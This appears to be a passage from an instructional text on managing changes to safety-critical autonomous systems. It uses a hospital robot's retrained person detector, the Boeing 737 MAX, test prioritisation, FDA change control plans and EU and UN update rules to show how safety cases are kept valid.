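The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump with the same specification as the old one. For a person detector, only an identical copy of the old model should qualify. A retrained detector takes the same images and produces the same kind of output, but matching the specification isn't enough because the specification doesn't fully describe the detector's behaviour.

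Staff changes can also require review. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a law firm's guide, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when personnel changes need this kind of review. A hospital that replaces experienced porters with agency staff should check whether its robot's safety case relies on what the former porters knew.

### What counts as a change to an autonomous system?

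Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, list changes that can undermine a safety claim without causing an obvious failure. They include retraining, recalibrated sensors, new tools, new users and newly discovered hazards. For the hospital robot, a list of triggers might include these:

| Change | Example | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The supplier adds images from another hospital | Labels, and the balance between groups of people |
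| Retraining | The supplier trains the detector on those images | Detection of every group, not just the intended one |
| New hardware | A technician fits a camera with a wider lens | Calibration and detection distance |
| New tool or permission | The robot gets an arm for opening doors | The hazard analysis, because the robot has new commands |
| New site | A second hospital has ramps | The operating domain and its scenarios |
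| Changed surroundings | Builders install a glass partition | Detection of the partition, and the robot's route |

The last change is easy to miss because the software stays the same and the supplier may never hear about the partition. The hospital could add a question about the robot to the form it already uses to approve building work.

Outside suppliers can also change part of a system without telling its owner. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that many AI applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The owner can't assume that the version it tested is still running. The owner could ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of updates, and run the same test questions every day to look for unexpected changes.

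### Tracing a change through the safety case

In a change impact analysis, engineers work out which safety claims a change could affect, which evidence no longer applies and which tests to repeat. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then collect new evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, taking into account how important each claim is to safety and how much the evidence will cost.

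Suppose the hospital robot often misses wheelchair users, so its supplier retrains the camera's person detector with more images of them. The supplier might sort the claims like this:

| Claim | Status | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop in 1.04 metres from 0.8 metres per second on a wet floor | Valid | The brakes and reaction time after a detection haven't changed | Keep the test results |
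| The camera detects wheelchair users | Invalid | The evidence comes from the old detector | Test the new one |
| The camera detects crouching children | Invalid | The evidence comes from the old detector | Test the new one, although children weren't the target |
| The detector responds in time | Uncertain | The new model may run at a different speed | Measure it on the robot's own processor |
| The camera and lidar rarely miss the same person | Uncertain | The new detector may share more errors with the lidar | Test both on the same encounters |
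| The monitor recognises unfamiliar images | Invalid | Retraining changed the features that the monitor measures | Recalculate the averages and threshold |

An "invalid" claim may still be true, but the old evidence no longer supports it. The claim about the monitor is easy to overlook because nobody edited the monitor. If the monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance, its averages come from the old detector's features and no longer apply.

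### Why a small change can affect unrelated behaviour

A detector uses the same weights for every image, so training it on one kind of person can change how it responds to another. A very simple detector shows how this happens. It describes each image with two features, f₁ and f₂, and reports a person if

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

is above 0.6. The weights w₁ and w₂ start at 0.3 and −0.05. A training step on an image of a wheelchair user raises the score for that image by adding a tenth of its features to the weights. The wheelchair user's features are 1 and 2, so the weights become 0.4 and 0.15.

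| Person | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | 1 and 2 | 0.2 (missed) | 0.7 (detected) |
| Crouching child | 2 and −1.5 | 0.675 (detected) | 0.575 (missed) |

The child's score changed by 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × −1.5), or −0.1, although she wasn't in the new training image. A real detector may have millions of weights, and retraining usually also changes how it calculates the features, so engineers can't predict the effect by looking at which weights changed. The supplier can reduce the problem by including images of children in the retraining, but it still has to test the result.

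The supplier should compare the old and new detectors encounter by encounter as well as on average. If each misses three people in 3,000 encounters, their miss rates are identical, but the new detector may miss three children whom the old one detected. The supplier should investigate each case that only the new detector misses before releasing it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how strengthening a function can undermine an earlier safety assessment, even without a trained component. The US aviation regulator's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (FAA, 2022) explains that the MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s. Boeing added a flight-control function, MCAS, so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Lion Air flight 610 crashed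 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing extended the function to lower speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, but it didn't update all the certification documents.

The FAA later commissioned a review by its own specialists, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, which produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019), the reviewers found that the certification documents didn't evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Boeing also hadn't sufficiently examined whether the data and assumptions it carried over from the previous 737 were still appropriate. According to FlightGlobal,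 the reviewers said that information about MCAS was fragmented and went to "disconnected groups", which made its implications hard to recognise.

The FAA (2022) lists reliance on a single sensor, repeated MCAS commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser among the resulting safety issues. These issues make each other worse. A false reading is more dangerous when each command can move the stabiliser further, and a limit on each command doesn't limit the total movement if MCAS can activate again. A review that considered only the increase in the limit on each command, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, could have missed the combined effect.

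In the redesign, Boeing used both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors and added safeguards against false readings, according to an FAA statement quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee.

Engineers should reassess the severity of a failure whenever they give a system more authority, even if its decision rules stay the same. If a hospital doubles its robot's top speed, a collision at full speed involves four times as much energy. A software agent that misunderstands an instruction can do more damage once it has permission to delete files.

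### Choosing which tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every update can take days. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, tried to reduce this work for two driver-assistance functions, distance keeping and lane keeping. They simulated seven vehicles in up to 22 driving scenarios. Running all 224 tests took about 59 hours.

Their method, CRISP, uses earlier results to calculate how close the old software came to breaking a safety requirement in each test. If a car must stay at least 20 metres behind another and its smallest gap was 25 metres, the margin is 5 metres. Engineers then run the tests with the smallest margins first. In the retrained detector example, the crouching child would be near the top of the list because her original score was only just above the threshold.

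Engineers can also skip tests if all seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario. They test only the vehicle with the smallest margin and assume that the others will get the same result.

Bombarda and colleagues tried the method on five updates. On average, CRISP's order revealed the failures earlier than random order or an existing method that looks for sudden jumps in the software's output. The existing method found its first failure sooner, though, after an average of 1.6 tests compared with 3.0 for CRISP, so it would be the better choice for a team that stops testing at the first failure.

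Skipping tests was riskier. At the setting that skipped the most tests, CRISP saved an average of 3.3 hours per update and identified about 79 percent of the failing tests. It performed much less well on one update, which made the lane-keeping software plan less far ahead. There it missed 17 of the 25 failing tests (68 percent) and saved about 3 of 9.5 hours. The vehicles had behaved similarly before the update but not after it.

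The updates were also unusually easy to catch. One limited the distance-keeping software to a tenth of its braking force, and each update caused 8 to 36 percent of the relevant tests to fail. A real update might cause a failure in only one of thousands of tests. None of the five updates involved a retrained model, whose behaviour could change even in tests with large margins.

A cautious team could use CRISP's order for quick checks during development, then run all the tests before release. Simulated tests can run in parallel, so ten computers could finish the 59 hours of tests in about six hours. The team should never skip tests for the most serious hazards, whatever their margins.

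### Change plans approved in advance

Reviewing every retrained model from the beginning could discourage useful improvements. The US medical device regulator, the FDA, therefore lets manufacturers ask for approval of future changes when they first apply to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may break the law. A plan has three parts:

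- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes that it can test. It also states whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will change in the same way.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It sets the pass marks in advance, and it can't release a version that fails them.
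- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them.

One FDA example is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided its ability to detect instability stays within a set margin of the original. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs new approval to advertise that ability, because the plan doesn't cover it.

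A change on the list still needs a new application if the manufacturer can't follow the protocol. In another example, the FDA had approved the retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer needed a new application because it couldn't determine the correct answers in the way it had promised.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. Otherwise, small losses could accumulate unnoticed. If five updates each reduced a detection rate by two percentage points, it could fall from 95 to 85 percent without any version looking much worse than the one before.

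### An update made under such a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses the old model.

The researchers, most of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version correctly identified 44.6 percent of the patients with the disease, up from 41.0 percent, and 88.0 percent of those without it, up from 86.6 percent. The versions agreed on 96.7 percent of patients, so they disagreed on ten. Together, these figures imply that the new version corrected eight errors and introduced two new ones that the averages alone would not have revealed.

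The plan allowed the new version to be up to ten percentage points worse on either measure. The new version easily met this standard and would have met a much stricter one. But a ten-point margin would be far too wide for the hospital robot, because a detector that originally missed 1 person in 1,000 could miss about 1 in 10 and still pass.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues used the same patients the manufacturer had used to validate the original version. This makes the comparison fairer, but reusing them for many updates would gradually weaken the test. Developers could favor changes that happen to suit those 300 people, even without training the model on their data. A plan for frequent updates should therefore include a supply of new test cases.

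Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4 percent) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity. It isn't necessarily a safety problem, because manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI. Manufacturers still have to watch for distribution shift.

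### Rules for other products

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change during the first one. The act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, so a vague one such as "improve detection" could cover almost any change unless the assessor rejects it.

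For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any feature that the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the old software or reach a safe state.

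This last requirement doesn't help with an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse. Manufacturers need a separate way to detect and withdraw such an update. The first assessment is also difficult for a retrained model, so until tests show otherwise, manufacturers should assume that retraining affects every approved feature that uses the model.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with machines that learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" develops in foreseeable ways. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. An independent body must assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning. These requirements can also apply to a machine that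 changes between updates, whereas the vehicle regulation is built around separate updates.

### Controls on learning in operation

Learning in operation leaves no obvious moment for a review, so engineers have to decide in advance what the system may learn. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* sorts changes during operation into four types, which could look like this for the hospital robot:

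| Type of change | Example | What engineers must show |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on safety functions | The robot learns which greeting visitors prefer | The learning can't affect steering or braking |
| Choice among options that are always safe | It picks one of three low speeds | Each speed is safe in all the conditions the robot might meet |
| Choice among options that are safe in some conditions | It uses a higher speed only on a dry, empty corridor | The robot confirms the conditions before each change |
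| Options that engineers can't check beforehand | It invents new ways to pass people | The robot can assess each option reliably during operation |

The last type is the hardest to justify, because the robot would have to do the work of a safety review within seconds. Until someone can show that it does this reliably, the hospital should prohibit such learning near people.

For the other types, fixed bounds are the most useful control, provided that a separate, unchanging part of the system enforces them. They should limit the behaviour itself, not just how quickly it changes. Suppose the robot may increase its top speed by at most 1 percent a day. After 30 days, its top speed could have risen from 0.8 to about 1.08 metres per second (0.8 × 1.01³⁰). Its stopping distance on a wet floor would then be about 1.7 metres instead of 1.04, although no daily change looked important. A fixed limit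 of 0.8 metres per second would prevent this.

In a **trial on a copy**, the approved version keeps driving the robot while a copy learns from the same sensor data. Engineers compare what the copy would have done with what the approved version did, and review the copy before using it, so continuous learning becomes a series of ordinary releases. But the copy doesn't control the robot during the trial, so engineers can't see from the trial how people would react to it. If the copy would have passed visitors more closely, for example, engineers can't tell whether the visitors would have stepped aside. The copy therefore needs a supervised test before it takes over.

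Rollback means returning to an earlier version. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether manufacturers have criteria or a plan for rollback. The hospital should save each approved version with its settings, decide which events will trigger a rollback, and practise rolling back. But the old version may no longer suit the building. If builders have installed a glass partition since that version was approved, the hospital has to test it with the partition too.

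Learning also makes it harder to pool evidence from several robots, because each one may learn to behave differently. The supplier could avoid this by collecting the data centrally, training one new model and installing it on all the robots after a review.

### Safety cases that update continuously

Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research showing that engineers still maintain most safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes. They propose linking each claim to its evidence and to monitors on the working system. If a monitor detects that an assumption is false, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, software reopens the claim, and engineers collect new evidence before closing it. Software could recheck simple claims automatically, while people would review the most important claims.

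So far, they have built only the part that works before deployment. When the results from one mathematical checking tool change, their software automatically rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument, but engineers still have to link results from a second tool by hand. Their nuclear inspection robot is an illustrative example, so the work doesn't show that the complete system would keep a safety case accurate during years of use.

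Lee and colleagues propose two tools and a registry for the safety cases of AI systems in general. One tool would help developers update a safety case after each test, the other would help regulators or independent assessors check it, and the registry would store the approved versions. The registry could help investigators find out which version applied when an accident happened. It would also let a regulator see whether a company had weakened a claim after failing to meet it.

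Automatic updates depend on correctly recorded links. After the hospital's supplier retrains the detector, the software will reopen the claim about unfamiliar images only if someone has linked the monitor's threshold to the detector's version. Otherwise, the claim will still appear valid. The supplier could look for missing links by making a harmless trial change and asking an engineer who hasn't seen the software's results to list the affected claims. Any claim that only the engineer lists may indicate a missing link.
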